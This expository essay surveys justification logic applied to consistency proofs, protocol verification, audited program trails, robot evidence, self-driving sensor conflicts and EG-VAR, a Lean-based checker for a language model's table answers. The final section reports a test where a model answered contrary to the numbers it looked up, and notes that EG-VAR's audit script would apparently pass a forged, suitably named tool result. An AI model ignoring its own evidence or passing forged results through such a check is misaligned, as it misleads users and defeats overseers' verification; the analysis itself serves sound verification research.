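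This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, which concerns the single formula "for all x, x does not code a proof of 0=1". *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) explains which selector proofs the theorem excludes. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs that s produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA can prove that the theorems of any finite part of its axioms are true, so, as Gadsby observed, any compact selector proof yields an ordinary PA proof of "for all x, F(x)". Gödel's theorem rules out an ordinary PA proof of consistency, and therefore also a compact selector proof of it. The selector proof described above is not compact, because more complex derivations require more of PA's induction axioms.

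Artemov argues that consistency concerns only derivations someone could write down, and that the single formula is too strong because it also covers nonstandard numbers. On this view PA does prove its own consistency, and he concludes that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

Selector proofs do not seem to remove the barrier for an agent deciding whether to trust a successor. A selector proof of consistency shows that, for every x, there is a proof that x does not code a proof of 0=1. This is the claim in the middle row of the table, but the agent needs the one in the last row. Gadsby's results also show that the formal proof requires little, because a system S selector-proves the consistency of a system W exactly when S proves that if S is consistent, then so is W. This implication is trivial when W is S itself.

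There is even a contrived selector for this case. Given x, it tests whether x codes a proof of 0=1. If x doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector has a contradiction, from which anything follows, and uses it to prove that x does not code such a proof. Artemov excludes such selectors by requiring a sound informal argument for consistency behind the formal proof. He points out that logicians already rely on informal judgment to decide which formulas express consistency. But a program can check only s and v, so somebody has to judge the informal argument.

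Selector proofs let a system certify some stronger systems. PA can selector-prove the consistency of PA plus an axiom called slow consistency, which is weaker than the usual statement that PA is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA cannot do the same for PA plus the usual statement.

A selector proof of consistency also does not show that a system's theorems are true. Gadsby states Artemov's result for consistent systems in general. One such system is T, which adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. T proves that, for every x, s(x) is a proof that x does not code a proof of 0=1 in T. T also proves that some number does code such a proof of 0=1.

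## Messages, program steps and sensor readings as evidence

A formal proof stays valid whatever happens later. An agent acting in the world also needs evidence about events, such as the arrival of a message, a step in a running program or a sensor reading. Logicians have adapted justification terms to each of these, and in each case the term has to record something the logic cannot derive.

### Proving that a message was sent

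Suppose A sends B an offer and later denies having sent it, or B denies having received it. A non-repudiation protocol is a procedure for exchanging messages that leaves each party with proof to show a judge. Studer, in *An application of justification logic to protocol verification* (2011), analysed a protocol that Zhou and Gollmann had proposed in 1996. It splits the message M into a commitment C, which is M in encrypted form, and the key K that decrypts it:

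1. A sends C to B.
2. B sends a receipt R back to A.
3. A sends K to a trusted third party T, who publishes it.
4. B gets K from T and decrypts the message.
5. A confirms that T has published K.

B has to give the receipt before the message is readable, so B cannot read the message first and then refuse to acknowledge it.

To describe this exchange, the logic must say whose evidence each term is. Multi-agent justification logics do so by attaching an agent to every justification assertion. Studer's version has two kinds of assertion:

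- t:ᴬF means that A believes F, or has seen F, on the evidence t.
- t:ˢᴬF means that A said F, and t is evidence of this that others can check, such as a message with A's signature.

The application axiom holds for both kinds. The proof checker (!) works only on the second kind, because one agent can check another's signature but not another's private beliefs. If x:ˢᴬC holds, the judge J can check A's signature on x, which gives !ᴬx:ᴶ(x:ˢᴬC). This means that J believes A said C, with the signature check as evidence. Studer's symbol for the check also names the agent who carried it out. The logic has no factivity, so what an agent says or believes need not be true.

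The basic evidence is three signed messages, which are the commitment x from A, the receipt y from B and the published key z from T. Studer also adds four facts about the protocol as axioms:

- C and K together give M.
- If T publishes K, then A must have sent K to T.
- If T publishes K, then B will see it.
- If B gives the receipt R, then B has received C.

The rules of the protocol belong to the constant specification, whereas the team's rule in the release example was a hypothesis. The constant specification gives every agent evidence for the protocol's rules. Every agent also has evidence that the others have such evidence, and so on, so the rules are common belief.

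### What the judge inspects

If A denies sending M, B takes the signed commitment to the judge. In the derivation below, p(z) is the message in which A gave the key to T. This message must exist if T has published the key.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x:ˢᴬC | B presents A's signed commitment |
| 2 | z:ˢᵀK | T has published the key |
| 3 | !ᴬx:ᴶ(x:ˢᴬC) | J checks A's signature |
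| 4 | !ᵀz:ᴶ(z:ˢᵀK) | J checks T's signature |
| 5 | [g·!ᵀz]:ᴶ(p(z):ˢᴬK) | g is J's evidence that T only publishes a key that A has sent |
| 6 | [(d·!ᴬx)·(g·!ᵀz)]:ᴶ(w:ˢᴬ(C∧K)) | d is J's evidence that the two statements combine |
| 7 | [h·((d·!ᴬx)·(g·!ᵀz))]:ᴶ([m·w]:ˢᴬM) | h and m rest on the rule that C and K give M |

Studer does not write out the terms in line 6, but internalization gives them this form, with w built from x and p(z). Line 7 means that the judge believes A said M. The judge's term contains two signature checks, !ᴬx and !ᵀz. The rest is general evidence about logic and the protocol, which would be the same in any other dispute.

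If B denies having received M, A presents the receipt instead. The judge checks B's signature on y and T's signature on z, and concludes that B has seen both C and K, and therefore M. That conclusion depends on the rule that B will see a published key, so the judge would wrongly reach it even if B never looked up the key.

The terms also show which signatures the judge relied on. Studer points out that the judge could also reach the conclusion in line 5 by accepting T's publication without checking T's signature, inferring that A's message p(z) exists, and checking A's signature on that message. The term would then be !ᴬp(z), and an auditor could see from it that T's signature had not been checked. An ordinary modal formula, "J believes that A said K", is the same in both cases.

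This second route may not exist in practice, because T might publish the key without passing on A's signature. Studer's logic cannot express this case, since anything an agent says in it comes with a signature. It also assumes that every agent has the keys to check everyone else's signatures. He proposes that a later version mark terms as signed or unsigned.

### A receipt for another message

Cryptographers had already found several attacks on protocols of this kind, yet Studer's derivation still succeeds. He explains that the formalization does not connect R and C. Suppose A obtains a receipt for an encrypted offer of $100 and later presents it to the judge as the receipt for an offer of $1,000. The judge checks B's signature, finds it genuine, and derives that B received the larger offer. Zhou and Gollmann's original protocol has labels that link the parts of an exchange, but Studer left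 them out because he modelled a single exchange, where parts of different exchanges cannot be confused.

A program could check every line of the derivation and every signature without detecting this attack. The false step is the axiom that a receipt R shows that B has received C, which is true only if R is the receipt for this particular C. Similarly, the engineer's log x might have come from last month's version of the program. A signature establishes who produced the evidence, but the record also has to identify what the evidence is about.

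In the coordinated attack problem, two generals have to agree by messenger on when to attack, and any message may get lost. *Justifications for Common Knowledge* (Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer, 2011) develops a logic with terms for each agent's evidence and for evidence that is common to all. According to Studer, modelling the generals this way shows a second obstacle, which is that a general who receives an unsigned message may have no evidence of who sent it.

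Studer derived his results by hand and reports no implementation. He believed his paper was the first to use justification logic to verify a protocol.

### Programs that keep a trail

The judge in Studer's protocol gets evidence from other people. A program can also produce evidence about itself by recording its own steps. *Justification Logic and History Based Computation* (Bavera and Bonelli, 2010) presents a small programming language that does this. Their journal article on the language, *Justification logic and audited computation*, followed in 2018.

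Their language builds on the Curry-Howard correspondence, under which a program of type F is a proof of F. A program can also have the type s:F, where s is a code for the program and its typing derivation. But running a program can change its code. For example, the program (λa.a) b applies the function that returns its input to the number b, and its type mentions the code (λa.a)·b. After one step the program is just b, whose code is b. Justification logic treats b and (λa.a)·b as different terms, so the type no longer fits the program.

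Bavera and Bonelli solve this by attaching a trail, which is evidence that the code in the type and the code of the current program are equivalent. They call a program together with its trail an audited unit. The first step of the example changes the unit as follows:

| | Program | Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (λa.a) b | Rfl |
| After | b | Trn(β(a.a, b), Rfl) |

Rfl is the empty trail. The entry β(a.a, b) records that the program replaced the variable a in the function's body with the input b, and Trn joins two trails. The type stays the same throughout and still includes the original code, so the unit shows both what the program was and how it reached its present form.

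The program can read this trail while it is running by replacing each symbol in the trail with a value or a function. To count steps, for instance, it replaces Rfl with 0, β with 1 and Trn with addition, so the trail above becomes 1+0. Bavera and Bonelli give the example of a program that returns 1 if it has taken more than five steps and 2 otherwise.

A more practical example is access control. Suppose a function called "delete" removes files, and a trusted function, "cleanup", calls it. An untrusted function, "bad", calls "cleanup" and passes it the name of the password file. Before deleting anything, "delete" inspects the trail and finds the permissions that all the functions in it share. Since "bad" has no permission to change files, "delete" raises a security exception.

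The trail also catches an untrusted function that only supplies the file name and then finishes. Stack inspection, a common safeguard, would miss this function because it checks only functions that are still running. But as printed, the definition of the trail's check assigns an empty set of permissions to every ordinary step. The set of permissions common to all steps would therefore always be empty, and "Delete" would refuse every caller. To correct this, ordinary steps should count as having all permissions.

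### When trails prove too much

Ricciotti and Cheney (2017) found a more serious fault in the language itself in *Strongly Normalizing Audited Computation*. Bavera and Bonelli's trails are proofs of equivalence, so one can reverse and chain them. But the result of inspecting a trail depends on when the inspection happens. If the step-counting inspection gives 1 on one trail and 2 on another, the inspection is equivalent to both 1 and 2, which makes 1 and 2 equivalent.

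Bavera and Bonelli had tried to prevent this by letting a program use each reference to a trail at most once. Ricciotti and Cheney showed that the problem remains, and that a trail exists between any two codes of the same type. The code in a unit's type may therefore be unrelated to how the program obtained its result, which defeats the purpose of recording it.

They fixed this by giving trails a direction. A trail from s to t now means that s turns into t when it runs, and the trail cannot be reversed. The inspection still turns into 1 on one trail and into 2 on another, but this doesn't give a trail from 1 to 2. They proved that no trail connects two different codes that have both finished running. They also proved that every program in the new language eventually stops, and formalized that proof in the proof assistant Nominal Isabelle.

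In their language, the number 2 can have the type "(1+1) is evidence for a number", with a trail showing the addition, and 6 can have a type that mentions the factorial of 3. A program that adds these numbers returns 8 and a trail that includes both earlier calculations.

Inspecting a trail is itself a step, so it adds an entry to the trail. One example program inspects its trail to count its steps, builds a pair of numbers, counts again and subtracts the first count from the second. Building the pair takes two steps, but the program returns 5 because the first inspection adds one step and running the instructions in sequence adds two.

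The basic evidence here is the original program with its typing derivation, and the individual steps. A checker that has the trail can confirm that each step follows the rules and that the last one produces the current program, but not that the computer actually took those steps. Different orders of evaluation leave different trails, and may even give different results when a program inspects its trail, so the record is accurate only if the interpreter recorded the steps correctly. The trail is also no evidence that the original program was the right one to run.

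Keeping trails takes a lot of computation. Ricciotti and Cheney (2018) note in *Explicit Auditing* that trails grow rapidly and that the computer has to simplify them after every β step. They worked out a more efficient method for a version of the language without types, and derived from it an abstract machine, a step-by-step specification of how to run programs. Bavera and Bonelli's 2010 paper reports no implementation.

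### Acting and sensing

Audited units record changes inside a program, but a robot must also track changes outside it. The situation calculus is a first-order logic language for describing such changes. A situation is a state of the world. S₀ is the initial situation, and DO(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Fluents are statements whose truth can change between situations. For example, BROKEN(y, s) means that object y is broken in s.

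One has to specify what each action changes and also what it leaves alone, since dropping a vase does not repaint the walls. This is the frame problem. Writing a separate axiom for everything that stays the same takes about two axioms for every pair of an action and a fluent, so 50 actions and 40 fluents would need 4,000. Raymond Reiter's solution is to write one axiom per fluent that lists everything that can change it:

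BROKEN(y, DO(a, s)) ↔ a = DROP(y), or BROKEN(y, s) and a ≠ REPAIR(y)

An object is broken after an action if the action dropped it, or if it was already broken and the action did not repair it. With one such axiom per fluent, and one axiom per action stating when that action is possible, the 50 actions and 40 fluents now need only 90 axioms. The method assumes that whoever writes the axioms has listed every way a fluent can change.

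Scherl, in *A situation-calculus model of knowledge and belief based on thinking about justifications* (2022), applies the same method to evidence. He treats "t is admissible evidence for X" as another fluent, E(t, X, s), and defines knowing X for the reason t as in Fitting's models, with situations in place of possible worlds. A single axiom then describes how evidence changes:

- If an action changes a fluent, the action itself becomes the evidence for the new state, and replaces earlier evidence about that fluent.
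- All other evidence carries over to the next situation.

Suppose the agent has evidence t₁ that a vase is not broken, and then drops it. The agent now knows that the vase is broken, and the justification is the term MKJUST(DO(DROP(vase), S₀)), which stands for the act of dropping it. The agent relies on the axiom that dropped objects break and has not looked at the vase, so it would draw the same conclusion if the vase had landed on a cushion.

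Sensing changes what the agent considers possible without changing the world. In Scherl's example, the agent cannot tell which of three situations it is in, and a fluent Q is true in two of them. The action SENSE_Q returns "yes" if Q is true and "no" if it is false. After a "yes", the agent rules out the situation where Q is false and knows Q, with the act of sensing as its justification.

The term for this justification records that the agent used the sensor, but not the reading. In Scherl's axioms, the act of sensing is admissible evidence for both Q and not-Q, and which one the agent knows depends on the situations it still considers possible. The axioms also define the sensor's reading by whether Q is true, so the reading is never wrong.

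### Evidence that outlives its subject

Scherl's rule for replacing evidence covers single fluents and their negations but not compound statements, so outdated evidence can come to support knowledge again. Let t be a photograph showing that the vase is blue and not broken. If the agent drops the vase, this statement becomes false and the agent no longer knows it, although t still counts as admissible evidence for it. If the agent then repairs the vase, the statement is true again in every situation the agent considers possible. By Scherl's definition, the agent now knows the statement from a photograph taken before the vase was dropped.

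One remedy would be to accept only evidence for single fluents as basic, and to derive compound statements again after every action. Scherl's agents could do this, because reasoning is also an action for them. The action THINK1 carries out every application step that the agent's current evidence allows. In the red barn example, an agent that has sensed a red barn must perform THINK1 once, applying the constant for "a red barn is a barn", before it knows that the object is a barn. These agents are not logically omniscient, because they know a consequence of their evidence only after they have derived it.

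The number of THINK1 actions measures how deeply the applications in a term are nested, not how much work they take, because a single THINK1 may involve a very large number of applications at once. The term (b·a)·c for P→P needs two THINK1 actions. The enormous term for version 20 of the engineer's program needs only 60, since each version adds three levels.

The basic evidence in this system is the agent's initial evidence and the actions it performs. Scherl calls his results preliminary, says that practical applications are limited, and reports no implementation. Anyone implementing the system would first have to correct the axiom for evidence. As printed, it joins the cases for old and new evidence with "and", so a term can count as evidence after an action only if it did before.

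### Taking evidence back

In Scherl's system, evidence loses its force because the world has changed, but evidence can also turn out to have been unreliable all along. Renne's *Multi-agent Justification Logic* (2012) combines justification logic with dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how communication changes what agents know. In his logic, communication can also eliminate evidence agents already had. The system is theoretical, and its basic evidence is whatever the agents start with or receive from one another.

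In the release example, suppose the engineer has pooled the evidence from the tests and the manager's waiver as r·x + v·w, and then learns that the machine that produced the test log x was faulty. If she discards x and rechecks what the remaining evidence supports, r·x no longer supports the release, but the pooled term still does because v·w is unaffected. With only □R, she could not tell whether the release is still permitted.

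Discarding x does not show that the tests failed. In a Fitting model, it changes which evidence is admissible but not the possible worlds, so the engineer may still believe, without a recorded reason, that the tests passed. She would give up that belief only if worlds in which a test failed were also added to the model.

Withdrawing evidence only affects conclusions whose terms contain it. If a log from version 3 turns out to be faulty, the record that the team restarted at version 10 shows no dependence on that log, so the variable y still supports every later release. To trace the fault to those releases, the team would have to keep a link from y to the old record.

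Someone also has to decide which evidence to withdraw. The engineer knew that the machine was faulty, but when a car's sensors contradict each other, the car may have no information about which one is faulty.

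## Automated cars with conflicting evidence

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes a car whose sensors disagree. Car A is driving towards an obstacle on a two-lane highway and must change lanes to get past it, while car B approaches from behind in the other lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, indicates that B is slow. A labels each piece of information with its source, so its record contains both radar:(B is fast) and lidar:(B is slow).

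A groups its evidence into the largest sets that contain no contradiction. Here there are two, one with the radar reading and one with the lidar reading, and both include everything else A has observed. Each set describes some possible worlds, and A searches for a plan that achieves its goals in all of them. If A's only goals are to drive slowly and avoid a collision, it can stay in its lane until B has passed. This plan works whether B is fast or slow, so A doesn't need to determine which sensor is wrong.

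### When two cars are in conflict

Now suppose that A wants to change lanes behind B if B is fast, and ahead of B if B is slow. No single plan fits both cases, so A may need B's help. With complete information, two cars are in conflict if each could achieve all its goals with the other's help but they cannot both do so. Since real cars have incomplete information, Damm and colleagues define conflict by what A believes:

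1. A finds the most valuable set of goals it could achieve, in every world it considers possible, if B did whatever A asked.
2. For each joint plan that achieves these goals, A keeps its own part and considers what B might do instead to achieve B's goals.
3. If B could upset every one of these plans, so that the two cars' goals are not all achieved, A believes it is in a possible conflict with B.

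For example, suppose the cars are side by side and A's only goal is to avoid a collision. A sees no conflict as long as it believes that B has the same goal. But if a broken-down car ahead leaves B with no way to avoid a crash, A assumes that B might do anything and believes there is a conflict.

Numerical weights determine which set of goals is most valuable. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the paper, gives the slow driver a weight of 2 for avoiding a collision comfortably, 1 for avoiding one without comfort, and 0 for comfort alone. It expresses the goals as formulas with time limits. The formula for avoiding a collision requires A's position to differ from both B's and the obstacle's for the next ten steps. As printed, it compares positions along the road but not lanes, so it would count two cars driving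 side by side as a collision.

### Four steps of cooperation

A and B try to resolve a conflict in up to four steps. Each step requires them to reveal or give up more than the one before, and they stop as soon as A has a plan that works in every world it still considers possible.

| Step | What the cars do | Lane-change example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share observations | B reports that it is fast. A trusts B more than its own sensors and rules out the worlds where B is slow. |
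| 2 | Share plans | A worries that B might brake. B says that it won't, so A can plan to change lanes behind B. |
| 3 | Share goals | B will not reveal its plan but agrees to adopt A's goal that B stay fast. |
| 4 | Give up goals | Both cars keep the goal of avoiding a collision. B also keeps its goal of driving fast, and A gives up driving fast and changing lanes immediately. |

In the last step, B has priority because it is in the fast lane. The weights used in that step have to reflect ethics and law, and Damm and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the preprint that defining them was outside its scope. If the record includes the weights, a checker can confirm that the cars chose the highest-scoring set of achievable goals, but not that the weights were right. Similarly, a checker can confirm that A followed B's report in the first step, but not that the report was accurate.

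### Labels instead of terms

The logic behind this procedure uses ideas from justification logic but is not one of Artemov's systems. Its basic labels, called belief atoms, stand for sources such as a sensor, a rule or a goal. A car must accept or reject everything from a source together. Labels can form groups, and {radar, rule}:F means that the radar's information and the rule together imply F. The main axiom for groups is that if a group supports a statement, so does any larger group containing it.

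Damm and colleagues leave out the sum operation because they found no meaningful use for it. But their axiom for groups has the same effect, since adding an irrelevant source to a group never removes the group's support for a conclusion. As with pooled evidence in the release example, someone who sees only the group cannot tell which sources mattered.

Each label also behaves like a box in modal logic, so every source "has" all the logical consequences of its information. This brings back logical omniscience, which the paper accepts so that the car can find every contradiction in its evidence. The labels also lose the structure of justification terms. The terms s·t, t·s and s·(t·t) all become the group {s, t}, which lists the evidence an argument used but not how the argument combined it.

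Under another axiom, a source now has the information that F was true a moment ago exactly when it had the information that F was true at that moment. This seems too strong for sensors, because it means a sensor can never correct an earlier reading unless the car treats the correction as coming from a new source. Suppose the lidar first reports that B is slow, and a later scan shows that B was fast at that time. By the axiom, the lidar must already have had the information that B was fast. Its information would then have been contradictory, which the logic does not allow for a single source.

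### Finding the sources of a contradiction

To trace a contradiction, a program first removes the labels and gives the remaining formulas to a satisfiability solver, which looks for a way to make them all true. If there is none, the program looks for a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of formulas that cannot all be true but could be if any one of them were removed. It then restores the labels. Suppose the record contains these three entries:

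- radar: B is fast
- lidar: B is not fast
- map: the highway has two lanes

The core contains the first two formulas, so the contradiction comes from the radar and the lidar. The same method can trace a conclusion to its sources. To find out why the car concluded that it should change lanes behind B, the program adds the formula "the car should not change lanes behind B" and finds a core. The labels on the other formulas in the core identify the sources of the conclusion.

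The longer preprint proves that, if no labelled formula contains another label, a set of sources is consistent in the logic exactly when its formulas can all be true together once their labels are removed. For the full logic, Damm and colleagues claim that the axioms are complete but only sketch the proof, saying that a full one would be too long.

There can be more than one minimal core. If B also reports that it is fast, then {radar, lidar} is one core and {B's message, lidar} is another. A program that stops after finding the first core will not show that the lidar conflicts with both the radar and B's message. Even with both cores, the car has to decide whether to rely on the lidar.

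A core also contains less information for a checker than a justification term does. The engineer's term r·x showed which rule she applied to which log entry. A core lists premises without a derivation, so a checker has to prove again that the conclusion follows from them. This is easy for two sensor readings but may be hard for a long list of rules.

### What ran on a computer

Damm and colleagues implemented their procedure in a Java program that uses the solver Yices. They tried it on variations of what they call a toy example, in which two cars hop between positions on a two-lane highway and can change lanes or drive at different speeds. The program has a separate model for each consistent set of evidence, with a copy of every variable for every time step. If Yices finds a way for a goal to fail, the car has no guarantee of achieving it.

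The paper reports no test on a vehicle and no running times. It argues that the procedure always stops, but under assumptions it calls artificial: the car's surroundings must stay the same while the program runs, new information can only rule out worlds, and the cars never get stuck waiting for each other's answers. The argument needs only a simple version of the part that extracts justifications. That version may return every formula involved, which would not narrow down the cause. An actual car would need time limits and monitors, which the paper leaves to future work.

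### From perception to decision

Hagemann, one of these researchers, later proposed a simpler logic with a wider range of uses in *Towards a Formalisation of Justification and Justifiability* (2021). He argues that a justification should cover the whole process from perception to decision and identify every source that contributed, including sensors, other vehicles, neural networks that classify images, control rules and traffic rules. In his logic, each source is again a label with its own box, but a source may now contradict itself. The car keeps information from all its sources, even when it conflicts.

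His example is a car that drives itself in some conditions but can ask the user to take over. It has eight pieces of information:

- o1: the lane is blocked.
- o2: there is a gap in the next lane, but not a large one.
- r1: if the lane is blocked, brake or change lanes.
- r2: change lanes only if there is a gap.
- r3: if the goal is to drive fast, do not brake.
- r4: if the goal is to drive considerately, change lanes only if there is a large gap.
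- g1: the goal is to drive fast, which the user chose for this trip.
- g2: the goal is to drive considerately, which the user chose as a default.

These cannot all hold, so the car asks the user to take over. The surprised user misses the gap. After this has happened several times, the user misses an appointment and complains to the manufacturer, which traces the problem as follows:

| Sources | What they imply together |
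|---|---|
| r3, g1 | Do not brake |
| o1, r1 | Brake or change lanes |
| o1, r1, r3, g1 | Change lanes |
| r4, g2 | Change lanes only if there is a large gap |
| o1, r1, r3, r4, g1, g2 | There is a large gap |
| o1, o2, r1, r3, r4, g1, g2 | Contradiction |

The last line includes every source except r2, and removing any one of these seven would resolve the contradiction. The car can use the small gap if it drops g2, or brake if it drops g1. But it could also drop o1 and ignore the obstacle. The logic treats these three options alike, and Hagemann says the logic cannot determine which sources to prefer.

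The fifth line derives a fact about the road from the car's rules and goals, as though wanting to drive fast and considerately were evidence of a large gap. Hagemann notices this and proposes an order of priority among sources to prevent it. His solver already accepts such an order, but he leaves the details to a later paper.

### Asking whether a conclusion is justifiable

Hagemann's main addition is that formulas can refer to "some group of sources" or "every group of sources". He calls a statement justifiable if some consistent group of sources implies it. A program can always decide such questions because the number of groups is finite, although eight sources form 255 groups. He wrote a prototype solver that avoids checking every group one by one.

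He asked the solver whether the car could keep all its rules and observations without contradiction. The solver found that it could by giving up both of the user's goals, and that it would then change lanes. When he asked whether the car could keep its rules and still consider braking, the solver found a solution that gave up only the goal of driving fast. These queries concerned a written example, and he reports no driving simulation or vehicle test. When the sources conflict, the solver reports only that no solution exists. The line-by-line trace above was derived by hand.

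He also suggests that the car should believe a statement if it is justifiable and its negation is not. This gives strange results in his own example. Any six of the seven conflicting sources are consistent, and together they imply that the seventh is wrong. So "the lane is not blocked" is justifiable, and so is "there is a large gap". The car therefore believes neither that the lane is blocked nor that the gap is small, even though no observation contradicts either one. It still believes that there is a gap.

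Treating every source alike also limits what the record can express about a neural network. If a classifier reports a pedestrian, the report's label identifies the classifier as the source, but not which features of the image led to the report or how often such reports are wrong. A checker treats the report as basic evidence, like the radar reading.

### Why more evidence never removes a conclusion

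Artemov's logic also offers no way to choose between conflicting sources. Let P be "the radar shows that B is fast" and F be "B is fast". With evidence x for P and q for P→F, the car derives [q·x]:F. Now let L be "the lidar shows that B is slow", with evidence y, and let p be evidence for L→¬F. The car also derives [p·y]:¬F, but it keeps [q·x]:F because the logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a conclusion.

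The two conclusions can also combine. If d is a constant for ¬F→(F→⊥), then (d·(p·y))·(q·x) is evidence for a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, a further constant gives evidence for any statement, such as "the road is empty". With factivity, the premises themselves are also inconsistent.

People usually treat a sensor reading as a good reason that later information may defeat. Logics that allow this are called non-monotonic, because a new premise can remove a conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a reason, as *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. Pandžić, in *Structured argumentation dynamics*, adds undermining attacks, which target the premise. All three can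 affect the radar's evidence that B is fast:

| Attack | Example | What it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The lidar shows that B is slow. | F |
| Undercutting | A mechanic reports that the radar is misaligned. | The step from P to F |
| Undermining | The recorded radar reading came from a corrupted file. | P |

Only the first gives a reason to think that B is slow. The other two remove a reason to think that B is fast, which leaves B's speed unknown.

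### Default reasons

Stipe Pandžić has developed versions of justification logic that include such attacks. *A logic of default justifications* says that standard justification logics lack a way to weigh conflicting reasons. *A logic of defeasible argumentation* (Pandžić 2022) presents a later system, in which t:F means "t is a defeasible reason that justifies F". The car starts with premises, such as x:P, and extends them with default rules. A default rule lets it add [q·x]:F if it has x:P and has accepted nothing that rules out [q·x]:F.

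Justification terms are most useful for undercutting. In the mechanic's case, the attack is u:¬[q:(P→F)], where u is the report. The formula means that u is a reason to deny that q supports the step from P to F. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), such a formula undercuts any reason that has q as a part. As with the engineer's faulty test log, a program can then find every conclusion that relied on the radar's accuracy by searching for terms that contain q.

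The same approach can handle rules with exceptions. In *Toward learning and reasoning in first-order justification logic*, Pandžić writes exceptions in the language of the logic, so the rules do not need a separate order of priority. A rule to trust the lidar could have an exception for heavy spray. But somebody has to know about the exception, and in the original lane-change example A has no information about which sensor is at fault.

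### Two ways to weigh the sensors

In that situation, the car has to compare the reasons themselves. *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI* (Pandžić and Graff, 2024) proposes two methods for assigning weights to justification terms. The first builds consistent sets of reasons, each as large as possible, and obtains the weights from this process. The second applies all the available reasons at once and compares those for a statement with those against it.

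Suppose A has the radar reading, the lidar reading and B's message that it is fast. If the first method begins with the radar, A accepts that B is fast. B's message agrees, so A adds it. The lidar's conclusion contradicts the set, so A leaves it out and plans to change lanes behind B. If A begins with the lidar instead, it accepts that B is slow, leaves out the radar and the message, and plans to change lanes ahead of B. The method can therefore produce two final sets, much like the two that Damm and colleagues' car forms from its radar and lidar.

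As an illustration that is not from Pandžić and Graff, suppose we score each reason by the share of final sets that contain it. The radar, the lidar and B's message would each score one half, so A could not decide. This resembles Pollock's principle of collective defeat. Under that principle, as *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* describes it, if we have equally good reasons for several statements that cannot all be true, none of them is justified.

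Under the second method, two reasons support "B is fast" and one, from the lidar, supports "B is slow". If all three have equal weight, A concludes that B is fast and changes lanes behind it. If the lidar had three times the weight of each of the others, A would conclude that B is slow. Pooling can settle a disagreement that the sets leave open, but poorly chosen weights can lead to the wrong conclusion.

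Pooling also assumes the reasons are independent. Suppose two programs in car A estimate B's speed from the same radar signal x, using rules q and q′. If the signal is faulty, both estimates may be wrong, but a simple total would count them as two independent reasons. The terms q·x and q′·x both contain x, so a program could check for shared sources before adding the weights. This seems a better argument for weighted justification terms than the totals alone, which can be computed without terms.

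Knowing how strongly the evidence supports each claim is also not enough to decide what the car should do. Even if the evidence strongly favours "B is fast", changing lanes could be dangerous if B turns out to be slow. Damm and colleagues' car first looks for a plan that works in both cases. One such plan is to stay in its lane until B has passed, which takes longer but does not depend on either sensor.

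## A language model's claims checked by a proof assistant

A language model can look something up, get a clear result and ignore it. In one test, a researcher changed a table of country populations so that Egypt had 12 inhabitants, then asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether Egypt or Yemen had the larger population. The model looked up both entries, got 12 and 25,252,000, and answered "Egypt". It gave this answer in all three runs, and again when the question began with "According to the table below".

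*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, describes a system called EG-VAR in which a language model looks things up and proposes an answer. The system labels the answer "verified" only if the proof assistant Lean accepts a formal proof of it, and otherwise abstains. Ren has tested the system only on questions about single tables.

### Four layers

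EG-VAR divides the work between four layers:

- **Tools** look up cells, count rows, and add or compare values. A Python program, the runtime, runs them and records each result.
- **Lifts** translate these results into statements about the world.
- **The Lean kernel**, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, decides whether a proof is valid.
- **The language model** chooses which tools to use and writes the proof.

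The design treats everything except the model as trustworthy. The model can propose any proof, but it cannot add axioms, so it cannot introduce facts of its own.

Facts enter through tool results. Ren calls a result "attested" if the runtime produced it in response to a tool call, and a rule named mkVerified creates verified evidence only from an attested result. Ren describes this rule as the sole source of verified evidence, but in the paper's appendix the lifts are also axioms that return verified evidence, and the audit script accepts a proof without mkVerified if it uses at least one tool result and one lift. In practice, the restriction depends on the runtime, which writes a tool result into the Lean file only after the tool call has succeeded.

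Lifts are necessary because a tool reports only what is in the table. It can find the row with the largest number in the column "diameter (km)", but somebody has to decide that each row stands for a crater and that the column "name" identifies it. Every table has its own list of lifts, and the list for country populations has 63. If no lift covers a question, the model cannot complete a proof and the system abstains.

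Language models did most of the auditing of what Ren calls the "audited" lifts. Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts, GPT-5.4 criticized the drafts, and Lean rejected any that were badly formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but did not edit individual entries.

Evidence also has one of four grades: verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A rule can lower the grade, for instance when the data is out of date, but no rule can raise it, so a conclusion never has a higher grade than its weakest premise. The tests don't cover the lower grades, because each run ends in either a verified answer or an abstention.

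### From a tool call to a checked proof

One of Ren's examples is the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?" The system answers it as follows:

1. The formal goal asks for a name and a value, together with verified evidence that the crater with this name has the largest diameter and that the diameter is this value.
2. The model requests the row with the largest entry under "diameter (km)", and the entry under "name" in the same row.
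3. The runtime runs the query and gets 78 and "cleopatra".
4. Two facts about the table result. Row r has the largest diameter, 78, and the name in row r is "cleopatra".
5. The model writes a proof that gives "cleopatra" as the name and applies a lift to the two facts.
6. Lean accepts the proof, and the system publishes the name that the proof contains.

If the model had written a different name at step 5, the evidence would not have matched the goal and Lean would have rejected the proof. This is how EG-VAR prevents the mistake about Egypt and Yemen. The model may still treat Egypt as larger, but it cannot prove this from the numbers 12 and 25,252,000.

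An auditor can recheck the Lean file without running the model. A script lists every axiom the proof depends on and confirms that each belongs to a permitted group, such as tool results or lifts for this table. The script recognizes these groups by the axioms' names, so a forged tool result with a suitable name would apparently pass. To rule this out, the auditor would have to compare the file with the log of tool calls or repeat the query. Unlike the messages in Studer's protocol, the tool results are not signed.

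### How close this is to justification logic

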